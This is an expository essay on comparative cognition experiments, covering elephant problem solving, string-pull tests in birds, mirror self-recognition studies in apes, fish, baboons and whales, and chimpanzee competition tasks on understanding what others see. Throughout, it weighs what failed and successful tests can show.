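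Elephants can hold a stick perfectly well. The proposed problem with using one to reach food is that an elephant finds and examines food with its trunk, which has an excellent sense of smell and a tip about as sensitive as a human fingertip. When the trunk grips a stick, the tip curls back and may close, so the elephant can no longer smell or feel what it is reaching for. That loss matters little when the elephant is using the stick to scratch its back. Experimenters had been treating the trunk as if it were a primate's hand, but a primate reaching with a stick keeps its nose and eyes free.

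The researchers then moved outdoors, where bars could not get in the way, and hung bamboo branches baited with fruit from an overhead cable. The yard contained sticks and an object to stand on, which was a plastic cube about 60 centimetres high for Kandula and an aluminium tub of similar height for the two females. Kandula already knew the cube as a toy, and keepers had trained all three elephants to stand on the tub.

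For six sessions of about 20 minutes each, Kandula sniffed and stretched towards the fruit but got none that was out of reach. He moved the cube in two of these sessions, but never towards the food. In the seventh session he got the fruit off a branch but couldn't pull the branch down. He walked away, came back a minute later, rolled the cube under the branch, stood on it with his front feet and took hold of the branch. He didn't do this again that day. The next day he started about two minutes after the first unreachable branch went up, and he used the cube nine times, including to look inside a toy fixed to a tree and to reach for blossom hanging over the edge of the yard.

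In further tests, the researchers put the cube up to 21 metres away, or hid it in a passage that Kandula could not see into when he entered the yard. He found it and brought it back in all five sessions. When they replaced it with a tractor tyre, he rolled the tyre into place and stood on it in three sessions out of four. Finally, they gave him three thick chopping boards and hung the food so high that he would need to stack all three. In the first of these sessions he got the food by standing on a large ball instead. He stacked two boards several times, but his trunk was still several inches short of the food.

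The researchers ran 28 sessions with the two females, the last 12 with both in the yard at once. The females reached for the food but never moved the tub or tried a stick. But people had several times seen Shanthi, as an adolescent, move objects and stand on them to reach things, so her failure at 33, whatever its cause, does not show that she had never been able to do it.

The outdoor test fits the proposal about the trunk, because Kandula ignored the sticks and stood on a cube, which left his trunk free. It does not prove the proposal, because the cube was also a favourite kind of object for a playful young elephant, and the researchers did not compare sticks with a tool that he could hold while keeping the tip of his trunk open. De Waal told Mirsky that elephants refuse to pick up a stick to reach food, which is slightly too strong. Foerder and colleagues cite a review of elephant tool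 use that includes one case of an elephant getting food with a tool held in its trunk.

### Insight or earlier practice

Foerder and colleagues concluded that Kandula had shown insight, because he solved the problem suddenly and without visible trial and error. *Insight in the Pigeon* (Epstein 1984) gives a well-known reason to be careful about this conclusion. It describes pigeons given a version of Köhler's box problem, in which they could peck a banana only by moving a box underneath it and climbing up. Pigeons that had learned to climb and peck, but never to push, did not push the box. Those that had also learned to push a box towards a green spot on the chamber wall solved the problem efficiently, in a way that looked like human problem solving. A pigeon that had learned to push a box about aimlessly took more than 14 minutes to stop it in the right place.

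Kandula's history resembled that of the successful pigeons. He had learned to stand on a tub, he had played with the cube, and people had seen him pushing objects. Foerder and colleagues reply that past training cannot account for the whole sequence of moving the cube, standing on it and reaching for food. But Epstein's pigeons had also learned their actions separately, so the same explanation could still apply to Kandula. Vonk (2020) repeats a warning by Povinelli and Henley that researchers should not assume an animal comes to a new task without relevant experience, which applies especially to a zoo animal with many toys.

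In Science News' *Young elephant struck by idea*, Sara Shettleworth, who studies animal cognition, says that even people who study human problem solving disagree about whether insight is a special mechanism. *Current Understanding of the "Insight" Phenomenon Across Disciplines* notes that any problem designed for insight can also be solved in other ways. The redesigned tests therefore removed a bad reason for thinking that gibbons and elephants cannot reason about such problems, but they did not show that these animals do so as people do.

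### Birds that hold food with their feet

The usual string test for birds is vertical, with food hanging below the perch. *An Experimental Investigation of Insight in Common Ravens (Corvus corax)* (Heinrich, 1995) describes how the bird must pull up a loop of string with its bill, set the loop on the perch and step on it before letting go, then repeat this until it gets the food. A bird that handles food with its feet might well have an advantage.

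Magat and Brown found this pattern in eight species of Australian parrot. The six species that passed all use their feet to handle food, while cockatiels and budgerigars, which do not, failed completely. But Krasheninnikova (2013), in *Patterned-String Tasks*, later gave the vertical string to ten cockatiels and six galahs, which do eat with their feet. All but one bird of each species pulled the string on their first attempt. Galahs gripped the string with their feet, while cockatiels slid it through their beaks or stood on the loop, and the cockatiels were faster. The body explanation for the cockatiels' earlier failure was therefore too simple, because their feet affected how they did the task but did not prevent them from doing it.

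The two species still differed when they had to choose between strings. Three of the six galahs could tell which of two crossed strings of the same colour led to food, but none of the cockatiels could. Since both species could handle string, this is better evidence of a difference in perception or understanding than the earlier failure was. Krasheninnikova warns against concluding much from two species, and notes that spectacled parrotlets, which, like cockatiels, do not hold food with their feet, did unexpectedly well on such choices.

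Gulls' webbed feet probably cannot hold a string. Lamarre and Wilson (2021), in *Waterbird solves the string-pull test*, therefore laid the string flat inside a clear box, with a piece of sausage in a small dish at the far end. They tested wild ring-billed gulls at their nests and left another piece of sausage within easy reach to check that the birds wanted the food. Of the 104 gulls that tried to get the sausage in the box, 26 succeeded, 22 on their first attempt. Before this, the only waterbirds to have taken a string test were two captive glaucous-winged gulls, and both had failed. If that species succeeds as often as ring-billed gulls do, two birds would both fail 56% of the time, even on a suitable test. Their failure should therefore lower a 50% estimate that the species has the ability only to 36%.

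A bird that pulls in food on a string does not necessarily understand how the string works. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* describes an explanation that needs no planning, in which the bird explores the string, happens to bring the food closer, and repeats whatever worked. Jacobs (2017), in *On the origins of physical cognition in corvids*, reports a test of this explanation on apes, peafowl and several members of the crow family, using strings that had to be pulled a few times before the food moved closer. Most of the animals still pulled the string all the way in, so they did not need to see the food approach. But the crows and their relatives seemed to choose between strings at random, which would be unlikely if they clearly understood how the strings worked.

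### What one success proves

Kandula was one of three elephants tested, and critics doubt that one animal can tell us much about a species. Benjamin Hart, who has studied elephant behaviour, told Science News that the result was not enough to change his view that elephant brains favour memory and social empathy over more integrative thinking. Kandula had also spent his whole life in a zoo, and Vonk thinks we may never know how well captive animals represent their species, because nobody can give wild animals the same tasks and training.

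Whether one successful elephant is enough depends on the claim. A single elephant that moves an object into place and stands on it to reach food disproves the claim that elephants cannot do this, however unusual that elephant is. If Hart's claim were that an elephant's brain is incapable of it, Kandula would be a counterexample. His success does not refute a claim that elephants rarely do it, or do it slowly. One success in three animals is compatible with almost any success rate in the species, since a 95% confidence interval, the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 1% to 91%. Even this treats a mother, her son and one other elephant from the same zoo as a random sample. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* cites the study when it lists insightful problem solving among the things Asian elephants do, which goes beyond what one elephant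 can establish about insight or about elephants in general.

The success also has to be clear, because when researchers test many animals, one may pass by luck. In one of Krasheninnikova's tasks, birds had to see which of two strings was connected to the food, and one of ten cockatiels passed. To pass, a bird had to choose correctly on the first trial and on at least eight of ten trials overall. A bird choosing at random would do this about 4.5% of the time, so at least one of ten guessing birds would pass about 37% of the time. The one pass is therefore weak evidence that any cockatiel can do the task. Kandula, by contrast, kept moving the cube to wherever the food was, day after day, and luck is not a plausible explanation for that.

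Researchers can easily miss an ability that only a few members of a species show. *How far will a behaviourally flexible invasive bird go to innovate?* reports that all nine blue tits in one study pulled up a string, but only one of twelve great tits did. If one great tit in twelve can do it, a researcher who tests five will see no successes about 65% of the time. Hanus, Mendes and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the Performances of Apes*, met the same difficulty when they tested whether apes would add water to float a peanut within reach. None of the chimpanzees in their first experiment did, but 20% of those they tested from other populations did.

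## The mirror test of self-recognition

To pass the mirror test, an animal must notice in a mirror a mark on a part of its body that it cannot see directly, and then touch the mark. Researchers take this as a sign that it recognises its reflection. Many also take it as a sign of self-awareness, which the American psychologist Gordon Gallup defines as the ability to be the object of your own attention. Most species tested have failed, and researchers have usually concluded that these species cannot recognise themselves. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, argue that many of these failures are false negatives.

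Gallup published the test in 1970. *Simian Selves* (Shmuely 2026) describes how Gallup's team worked with four wild-born chimpanzees. Each spent two days alone in a small cage and then ten days getting used to a mirror in front of it. The team anaesthetised the chimpanzees and put odourless, non-irritating red dye above one eyebrow and behind one ear. After they recovered, the chimpanzees attended to the marks, which they could see only in the mirror. Two other marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror did not inspect their marks during half an hour in front of one. Macaques failed too, and Gallup considered the difference between monkeys and chimpanzees decisive.

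Later experimenters have usually worked in four steps, though many studies leave one out:

1. The animal lives with a mirror for days or weeks. Animals that go on to pass typically treat the reflection as another animal at first, then make odd, repeated movements in front of it, as if checking whether it moves when they do (researchers call this contingency testing), and finally use the mirror to look at themselves.
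2. The experimenters apply a colourless sham mark where the animal cannot see it directly. If the animal touches it, it is reacting to the feel of the mark.
3. They apply a coloured mark in the same area and watch the animal without a mirror.
4. They uncover the mirror. The animal passes if it now touches the mark and did not do so before.

Steps 2 and 3 guard only against false positives. Experimenters can guard against false negatives by adding a mark that the animal can see directly, as a positive control for whether it notices and cares about marks. Gallup introduced this control, but few studies have used it since.

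Gallup also tested chimpanzees that had been taken from their mothers soon after birth and reared alone, and they showed no sign of recognising themselves. Shmuely treats this as evidence that self-awareness depends on early social experience. That may be so, but a chimpanzee raised this way might also be too disturbed to take much interest in a mirror or a spot of dye.

### Other reasons to fail

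Gorillas were a puzzle for years because they failed the test while orangutans, which are less closely related to humans and chimpanzees, passed it. In 1981 experimenters marked two adult gorillas and saw no response to the marks. One gorilla that did pass was Koko, whom humans had reared and enrolled in a language programme. Daniel Povinelli, a biologist, proposed that gorillas had lost the ability during evolution and that Koko's intense tutoring had restored it. A less dramatic explanation is that gorillas generally do not gaze at each other's faces, so they do not look straight at their reflections either, and Koko had never learned to avoid looking at faces.

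Researchers later reported that Xebo, a male raised among other gorillas at Barcelona Zoo, also recognised himself, so human tutoring is not necessary. Gorillas' avoidance of faces may not explain every failure, because the two gorillas tested in 1981 spent time looking at the mirror. But Koko and Xebo are enough to refute the claim that gorillas cannot recognise themselves.

Dogs pay little attention to their reflections but a lot to smells. In 2017 Alexandra Horowitz reported that dogs spent longer investigating their own odour when it had been modified, and Kohda and colleagues describe this as passing an olfactory version of the mirror test. A dog might sniff longer at any familiar smell that had changed, so the result is weaker evidence of self-recognition than a chimpanzee touching its eyebrow. But it does show that a mirror test leaves out the sense dogs rely on most.

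An animal may also see the mark and not care about it. Even chimpanzees soon lose interest in marks. To make the mark matter, one experiment used chocolate cream, a favourite food of marmosets, which are small South American monkeys. These marmosets had already learned to find hidden food with a mirror, but they did not wipe the cream off their heads, and tried to eat it off the reflection. This failure is much more informative than usual, since the animals plainly noticed the mark and wanted it. Kohda and colleagues object that the marmosets had no practice in eating chocolate off their own bodies, but concede that the behaviour probably indicates a failure to recognise their own faces.

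Pigs, capuchin monkeys, African grey parrots and several other animals can use a mirror to find things but fail the mark test. Kohda and colleagues suggest that these animals had already recognised themselves and merely ignored the mark. Most other researchers think that an animal can learn where reflected objects are without knowing who is in the reflection, as the marmosets seem to have done.

Even in species that researchers credit with self-recognition, many individuals fail. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, collected these approximate pass rates:

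| Species | Animals tested | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | 40% |
| Gorilla | 15 | 30% |
| Orangutan | 6 | 50% |
| Magpie | 5 | 40% |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 | 100% |
| Asian elephant | 3 | 30% |

Some of these percentages come from very few animals. One of three elephants passed, as did two of five magpies, and a 2020 attempt to replicate the magpie result found no evidence of self-recognition. The chimpanzees' rate is more reliable. In their 2025 review, Kohda and colleagues call it highly irrational to conclude that a chimpanzee that passes is self-aware and one that fails is not. Chimpanzees might differ in how well they work out what a mirror does, but it is hard to believe that more than half of them have no sense of self.

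The most informative failures come from humans. In 2011 Broesch and colleagues reported giving the test to Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old. According to Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, 2 of the 82 passed, compared with 60–85% of middle-class Western children at 20 months. Nobody doubts that a six-year-old is self-aware, so these results offer a rare chance to measure the test's sensitivity directly. If animals that recognised themselves passed as rarely as these children did, ten failures would lower a 50% estimate that a species recognises itself only to 44%. The children's upbringing, or how they interpreted the experimenter's behaviour, must have greatly affected their results, even though the test seems to need no instructions.

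### A fish that eats parasites

Masanori Kohda's laboratory in Osaka first tried the mirror test on a cichlid, because some social cichlids recognise each other individually. The cichlid failed, National Geographic reported, and the team turned to the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that picks parasites off larger fish. It mainly eats a crustacean that looks like a small brownish dot. The researchers injected a dot of brown plastic just under the skin of the wrasse's throat, where the fish could see it only by swimming upwards in front of a mirror. Wrasses cannot touch their throats, but they can scrape them against a rock or the bottom of the tank. In the first experiment, published in 2019, three of the four fish scraped their throats.

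For the 2022 study, students who had not worked on that experiment repeated it with eight new fish. None scraped its throat when it had no mark, a colourless sham mark, or a brown mark but a white sheet covering the mirror. When the students removed the sheet, all eight scraped their throats, about 2.3 times an hour on average. The fish scraped other parts of their bodies about 3.5 times an hour in every condition, so the mark had not simply made them restless.

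The researchers then gave each of six more fish a green, a blue and a brown mark at different times. All six scraped at the brown mark, and none scraped at the green or blue one. If the researchers had used only green marks, they would have reported that every fish failed. The brown mark always came last, so the fish had a few more days' practice with the mirror, but practice cannot be the main reason, because other wrasses scraped at brown marks within two hours of first seeing a mirror. This is a clearer false negative than the gibbons' failure with flat strings, because the same animals failed one version of the test and passed another.

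By 2025 the group had counted 37 passes among 38 fish with a brown mark and a mirror covering one whole side of the tank. This count evidently leaves out the fish that had never seen a mirror when they were marked. About a third of those fish did not scrape.

### Objections to the wrasse experiments

In 2020, Gallup and his colleague James Anderson reviewed fifty years of mirror studies and accepted the evidence for self-recognition only in chimpanzees and, to some degree, orangutans. They wanted positive results from repeated studies, ideally in different laboratories, a reasonable number of animals that passed, and further experiments to exclude other explanations. For the wrasse, the most serious alternative explanation was that the fish could feel the plastic mark. A faint itch alone might not make a fish scrape itself, but it might do so if the fish also saw a parasite on what it took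 to be another fish.

Rhesus macaques normally fail the mark test, but macaques with surgical implants on their heads examined themselves in a mirror. The experimenters thought the monkeys found the implant more interesting than paint. Frans de Waal suspected instead that the monkeys had learned to connect what they felt with what they saw, which need not involve recognising themselves.

The 2022 experiments answer much of this. When Kohda and colleagues injected the mark three millimetres deep, where the fish could presumably feel it, six fish scraped their throats as often without a mirror as with one. With the usual shallow mark, no fish scraped without a mirror. This shows that the shallow mark was not painful, but the fish may still have felt it. Better evidence came from six marked fish that could see a marked neighbour through glass. If the itch explanation were right, the plastic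 in their throats and the sight of a brown mark should have been enough to make them scrape, but none did in two hours.

Gallup and Anderson had also recalled two macaques that had stopped threatening their reflections but started again when someone moved the mirror to another side of the cage. These monkeys had apparently learned only that the stranger in that particular place was harmless. When Kohda and colleagues moved a mirror to the other end of the tank, six wrasses that had got used to it showed no aggression. The researchers admit that the fish might still have taken the reflection for one particular harmless fish, wherever it appeared.

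De Waal raised a different difficulty in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019). The wrasses swam upside down and repeated odd movements hundreds of times a day in front of the mirror, and he thought it speculative to call this contingency testing. The later experiments do not really establish what those movements are for, but the argument about the brown mark does not depend on their purpose.

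One of Gallup and Anderson's requests remains unmet, because the new students, though a fresh team, worked in Kohda's laboratory, as did everyone who ran the later experiments described below. Given the number of fish and the size of the difference between brown and green, chance is not a plausible explanation, but a mistake in the laboratory's methods could still explain the result.

### Photographs and fish new to mirrors

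In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) tested unmarked fish, to which the itch explanation cannot apply because they have nothing in their throats to feel. They took eight wrasses that had lived with a mirror for a week but had never had a mark, and showed each a photograph of itself with a brown dot added to the throat. Six of the eight scraped their own throats. None did so when the photograph had no dot, or when it showed a familiar fish with a dot.

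Three of the six fish scraped only once in the hour, and one made 14 of the 22 scrapes. The researchers also showed the photograph with the dot before the one without it, so the fish may have found the first photograph more novel. But unmarked wrasses almost never scrape their throats, so even a single scrape is meaningful.

The same paper reports how ten fish reacted to photographs before they had seen a mirror and after they had passed the mark test. Wrasses attack strangers, so the researchers counted attacks over five minutes.

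| Photograph | Attacks before seeing a mirror | Attacks after passing the mark test |
|---|---|---|
| Own face, own body | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Stranger's face, stranger's body | 26.6 | 20.2 |
| Own face, stranger's body | not tested | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face, own body | not tested | 19.0 |

The fish evidently learned from the mirror what they looked like and relied on the face, but they may only have come to regard that face as a familiar, harmless fish. To check this, Kohda and colleagues used the fact that territorial fish tolerate a neighbour that stays put but attack one that leaves and returns. After a day's absence, a photograph of a neighbour drew 9.1 attacks on average and a photograph of the fish itself drew 1.5. This suggests that the fish did not see their own face as just another familiar fish, but they had been living with their reflections for months and with the neighbour for four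 days, so the two faces were not equally familiar.

Gallup and Anderson held that animals marked before they first see a mirror should not pass the test, because they have had no chance to learn that the reflection is their own. In the 2022 study, five of nine wrasses marked this way scraped their throats within two hours, less often than fish with mirror experience and usually later. Kohda and colleagues said at the time that the result could count for or against self-recognition.

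In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment with nine fish and filmed them closely. Seven of the nine began by attacking the mirror, for a median of about nine minutes. After a pause, all nine made what the researchers regard as contingency tests, approaching the mirror, lining themselves up with it and gazing. Six fish scraped their throats within two hours, always after their last contingency test, and the quickest did so about half an hour after first seeing the mirror. On later days, three fish carried pieces of shrimp up from the bottom of the tank, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down, as if watching how the reflection behaved.

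Sogawa and colleagues argue that fish could not recognise themselves so quickly unless they already had a sense of self, because learning by association would take longer. The speed makes weeks of gradual learning an unlikely explanation, but it does not exclude learning altogether. Other experiments have found that cleaner wrasses can form a lasting memory from a single trial, and half an hour in front of a mirror gives a fish many chances to notice that the fish in the mirror moves when it does. The fish also did contingency tests before they started scraping, which looks like learning too. Two chimpanzees that did nothing for thirty minutes in 1970 are a poor standard for judging whether the fish were unusually fast, and nobody seems to have collected better data on apes.

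### Baboons and a laser pointer

Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, show that a failure can be much more informative when the experimenters have planned for it. They set up mirrors near places where two troops of wild chacma baboons in Namibia came to drink. Painting marks on the baboons would have meant catching them, so an experimenter stood five to ten metres away, shone a weak laser pointer on them and moved the spot slowly to attract their attention.

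The team shone the laser on the baboon's hand or foot, where the baboon could see it directly, and on its cheek or ear, both when no mirror was in view and while the baboon was looking into the mirror.

| Where the spot was | Baboons | Tests | Tests in which the baboon touched the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or foot | 91 | 123 | 64% |
| Cheek or ear, no mirror | 85 | 103 | 1 test (1%) |
| Cheek or ear, looking in the mirror | 51 | 135 | 1 test (1%) |

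If baboons that recognised themselves had touched the spots on their faces even a tenth as often as the spots on their hands, they should have done so in eight or nine mirror tests, not one. The baboons could see a laser spot, wanted to investigate it and could touch it, so failure to see the mark, lack of interest and clumsiness are all poor explanations for the result. The sample was also far larger than usual, since mirror studies rarely have more than ten subjects. Ahmad and colleagues repeat the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and then argue, more accurately, that their negative result is relatively robust.

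The study leaves several questions open. The team did not check how bright the spot looked in the mirror from different angles. The baboons may have been so fascinated by the mirror that they ignored everything else, which the tests on hands and feet could not reveal because they used no mirror. The baboons had also spent little time with the mirror before a test, a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of 200, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees had ten days. Wild chimpanzees gave no sign of recognising themselves in a large mirror that researchers left in their forest for three years. Chimpanzees have the best record in captivity, so some of the baboons' failure may also be due to living in the wild. Ahmad and colleagues suggest testing how sensitive their method is by trying the laser on both wild and captive chimpanzees.

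The baboons did learn something about mirrors. They sat at an angle to look at the reflected surroundings and turned round as though comparing the two views. When they saw a dominant baboon approaching in the reflection, they often startled and looked over their shoulders, although they may have heard it coming. Some adult males made friendly faces at their reflections from very close, which two real males would be unlikely to do with each other.

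Chang and colleagues trained rhesus macaques to link what they saw in a mirror with what they felt on their own bodies, after which the monkeys passed the mark test about as well as chimpanzees. Critics say that extensive training can produce the required response without understanding, but the macaques also began, without being taught, to use mirrors to groom under their chins and inspect their genitals. Whether the training created the ability or only removed an obstacle to it, macaques' earlier failures did not show that their brains are incapable of mirror self-recognition. Those failures, like the baboons', are good evidence about what monkeys do without such training.

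### One whale in 2001

A single pass can be as hard to interpret as a failure. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of four whales at the New York Aquarium, made in 2001 when a mirror was fixed to the outside of one window of their pool. Two of the whales hardly went near the mirror, and one of these may have had cataracts. The other two, Natasha and her seven-year-old daughter Maris, did things at the mirror that the researchers count as self-directed, such as rolling over and biting their own bubbles. Maris bit bubbles 34 times at the mirror and never at the transparent panel used for comparison.

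Trainers then marked these two with black lipstick, or with clear gloss as a sham. Maris failed all 15 of her tests. Natasha took 14, 13 of which still had usable recordings, and passed one. In that test the mark was behind her right ear, and she kept that side of her head towards the mirror for 85% of her time there, compared with 35% before the trainers marked her. She also pressed the marked area against the glass on six of her swimming laps.

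This is weak evidence that Natasha recognised herself. She already preferred to look at the mirror with her right eye, and the 35% comes from only 23 seconds at the mirror. The researchers never put a coloured mark on her when the mirror was absent, so they do not know whether she would have pressed the spot against an ordinary window. Her failures are also weak evidence that she cannot recognise herself, because in ten of the 13 tests she never came to the mirror after being marked.

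Whales have no hands, so the researchers had to treat turning the marked area towards the mirror as the equivalent of touching it. Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, note that people disagree about which dolphin behaviours count as an equivalent. In their own experiment, they marked dolphins around both eyes at once, with visible dye on one side and transparent dye on the other, so that a dolphin interested in the visible mark should favour that side. A similar design would have controlled for Natasha's preference for her right eye.

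Mildener and colleagues also think Maris's behaviour suggests self-recognition, despite her 15 failures. They have some support from Gallup himself, who proposed in 1994 that self-directed behaviour is already evidence. But if failures never count against an animal, the mark test can only add species to the list of those credited with self-recognition.

### What passing shows

The psychologist Robert Mitchell argues that even an undisputed pass requires only two abilities. The animal has to understand that things in a mirror correspond to things outside the mirror, and it has to match the movements it sees with the movements it feels itself making, which he calls kinaesthetic-visual matching. An animal with both abilities could work out that the marked body is its own without any idea of itself as an individual with a past, a character or a future death. Gallup came to believe that self-recognition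 implies much more, including the ability to attribute mental states to others and to reflect on death.

The wrasse photographs bear on this disagreement because a fish cannot recognise itself in a still image by matching movements. Kohda and colleagues conclude that the fish have a mental image of their own faces and therefore have private self-awareness. They take the term from Alain Morin, who uses it for awareness of things that others cannot observe, such as one's emotions, sensations and goals. He distinguishes it from public self-awareness, which is awareness of one's visible attributes, such as behaviour and physical appearance.

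The photographs do not fully support the conclusion. The fish recognised their faces only after they had spent time with a mirror, and Kohda and colleagues themselves suggest that the fish first learn whose face it is by matching its movements to their own. The fish then remember how they look, but Morin's definition places physical appearance under public self-awareness. The experiments show that a wrasse can do more than match its own movements to a reflection from moment to moment, but not that it is aware of its emotions or goals. Morin has continued to argue that passing the mark test need not involve such awareness.

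Researchers who infer from a failed mirror test that an animal is not self-aware are making two inferences. A well-controlled failure like the baboons' supports the first, that the animals do not recognise themselves in mirrors. The second, that they lack self-awareness, assumes that a self-aware animal would recognise its reflection, and this depends on what kind of self-awareness is in question. Any animal that moves about must have some sense of the size and shape of its body, or it would keep bumping into things. In humans, recognising oneself in a mirror is also separable from understanding other minds. Children recognise themselves in mirrors long before they can work out that someone else holds a false belief, and some adults with brain damage can no longer recognise their reflections but still understand what other people are thinking.

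## Whether chimpanzees know what others see

In their 1997 book *Primate Cognition*, the comparative psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call found no good evidence that chimpanzees understand what others see, want or know. In 2008 they concluded that chimpanzees understand all three. They changed their minds largely because of experiments in which chimpanzees competed for food, whereas many of the earlier failures came from experiments in which chimpanzees begged from people. Some researchers still reject the newer conclusion, arguing that such experiments cannot distinguish a chimpanzee that understands seeing from one that only knows how others behave when they face a certain way.

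### Sarah and the videotapes

Premack and Woodruff (1978) began this research by asking whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind". They defined this as attributing mental states, such as purposes, knowledge and beliefs, to oneself and to others. They called it a theory because mental states are not directly observable and can be used to predict what others will do.

Their subject was Sarah, a 14-year-old chimpanzee that had learned a simple visual language. She watched videotapes of a person in a cage trying to reach bananas that hung from the ceiling or lay outside the bars. In two of the four tapes a box was also in the way, and in one of those it held heavy cement blocks. The trainer then gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room until she had chosen, so that she could not take cues from him as Clever Hans had from his questioners. She chose correctly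 in 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes were on the tape with the cement blocks.

Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had understood what the person wanted, but they accepted that this experiment could not show whether she had done so or had only recognised a familiar sequence of actions and picked the photograph that completed it. In a later test the person was locked in a cage, and the correct photograph showed a key. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, notes that Sarah may simply have associated doors with keys.

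### Begging from people who cannot see

The best-known failures came from the biologist Daniel Povinelli's laboratory in Louisiana. *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing* (Povinelli and Eddy, 1996) reports tests of chimpanzees that had learned to beg for food with a gesture. In each test the chimpanzee could beg from either of two people, only one of whom could see it. A chimpanzee that ignored what people could see would choose correctly about half the time.

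The chimpanzees begged from a person who faced them rather than one who had turned away. But they begged from either person when one had a bucket over their head and the other did not, or when one wore a blindfold over the eyes and the other wore it across the forehead.

Someone who understands seeing would treat these as versions of one problem, because a bucket blocks a person's view just as turning away does. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that chimpanzees respond to how others behave without reasoning about what others see. *Do Tonkean macaques perceive what conspecifics do and do not see?* (Canteloup, Piraux and colleagues, 2016) quotes their description of the chimpanzees' behaviour as "completely governed by observable entities and events".

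This failure was more informative than the gibbons' failure with flat strings. The chimpanzees chose correctly when one person had turned away, so they evidently wanted the food, could make the gesture and knew that it mattered whom they begged from. That condition served as a positive control, but it could not show whether chimpanzees use everything they understand about seeing when they beg from a friendly human.

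Other early results were mixed or negative. When chimpanzees had to choose between a person who knew where food was and one who did not, they sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They showed no preference for a person who had spilled their juice by accident over one who had poured it on the floor on purpose. Tomasello and Call wrote in their 1997 book that there was "no solid evidence" that nonhuman primates understand the mental states of others. In 2008 they described the book as having concluded that these animals do not understand such states. This is a stronger claim than the original, and the evidence was not all negative, since fieldworkers had seen chimpanzees apparently deceive one another. Heyes (1998) was also sceptical, and judged in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* that twenty years of work with apes had made no substantial progress on the question.

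### Competing for two pieces of food

Hare, Call and colleagues reported a different kind of test in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). (Conspecifics are members of the same species.) They put two chimpanzees in rooms on opposite sides of a third room containing two pieces of food. One chimpanzee was dominant, meaning it usually won when the pair competed for food, and the other was subordinate. Both could look under their doors into the middle room. One piece of food lay in the open, where both could see it. The other lay on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it.

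A dominant chimpanzee takes any food it can see, so a subordinate that knows what its rival can see should go for the piece hidden from the rival. Subordinates chose that piece much more often than the one the rival could see. The researchers then checked several other explanations for this result.

| Other reason to go for the hidden food | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The subordinate avoids whichever piece the dominant is walking towards | The subordinate gets a short head start and must choose first | Still prefers the hidden food |
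| The dominant frightens the subordinate by staring at the visible piece | The dominant's door is closed before the subordinate chooses | Still prefers the hidden food |
| The subordinate likes food beside a barrier, or expects the barrier to slow the dominant down | The barrier is transparent | Chooses both pieces equally often |
| The subordinate learns during the experiment what works | Comparison of early and late trials | No difference |

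The transparent barrier is the most informative of these controls because it stood in the same place as the opaque one and differed mainly in that the dominant chimpanzee could see through it.

### One repeat that failed and one that succeeded

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat the result in eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. They first questioned how the original team had measured a subordinate's choice. The original team had made no video recordings. After each trial, two experimenters had agreed on which piece of food the subordinate had been heading for when it was about halfway there. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli found that their own chimpanzees often walked straight over one piece of food on the way to the rival's door, so they instead recorded which piece the subordinate reached for first and had a second observer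 check this on video.

In their main repeat, the subordinates again got more of the hidden food than the visible food. But they did not consistently reach for it first. Of the six chimpanzees in the subordinate role, three tended to reach first for the hidden food and three for the visible food. They got more of the hidden food because the dominant usually took the visible piece. The amount of food a subordinate gets is therefore poor evidence of what it knows, so the argument depends on which piece it reaches for first.

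Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also proposed that subordinates are used to feeding at the edges of a group and so prefer food near any solid object. In one experiment, the subordinates in 9 pairs favoured food behind an opaque barrier, while those in 5 pairs favoured food in the open. When the barrier stood to one side and hid nothing, the figures were 10 and 4, which suggested that subordinates were responding to the barrier rather than to what the dominant could see. But in a repeat, the figures were 3 and 3 when the barrier hid the food, and 6 and 5 when it stood to the side. Their explanation therefore did no better than the one they were testing.

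Their negative result is weak evidence for other reasons too. With only six animals, the study could detect only a very strong preference. The room was smaller than in the original study and the two pieces of food were closer together, partly because an early draft of the original paper had given them the wrong distance. The dominants also learned that there was always food behind the barriers and began to look there as soon as they came in. Hidden food was then no longer safe, so even a subordinate that understood seeing had less reason to choose it. When Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli taught the dominants not to expect food there, the subordinates favoured the hidden piece slightly more, but still not reliably.

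In 2007 Juliane Bräuer and colleagues repeated the experiment successfully. Subordinate chimpanzees went for the hidden food whether they entered at the same time as the dominant or had a head start. According to Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*, Bräuer's team attributed the earlier failure to low statistical power and problems of method. Call and Tomasello worked on both the original study and Bräuer's, so the second was not a fully independent check.

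### The revised verdict

In another competition experiment, in 2001, Hare's team hid a single piece of food while the dominant chimpanzee either watched or did not. Subordinates mostly went for the food when the dominant had not seen it hidden, and left it alone when the dominant had. They were also willing to take it if the researchers replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not. They evidently kept track of what a particular rival had seen.

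Chimpanzees also competed with a person who sat in a booth and pulled food away if they reached for it. They preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one, although they could not see the person while they were reaching. In another version, the person looked down and could only hear them. One tunnel had a noisy door halfway along and the other had a silent one, and the chimpanzees mostly chose the silent door from the first trials.

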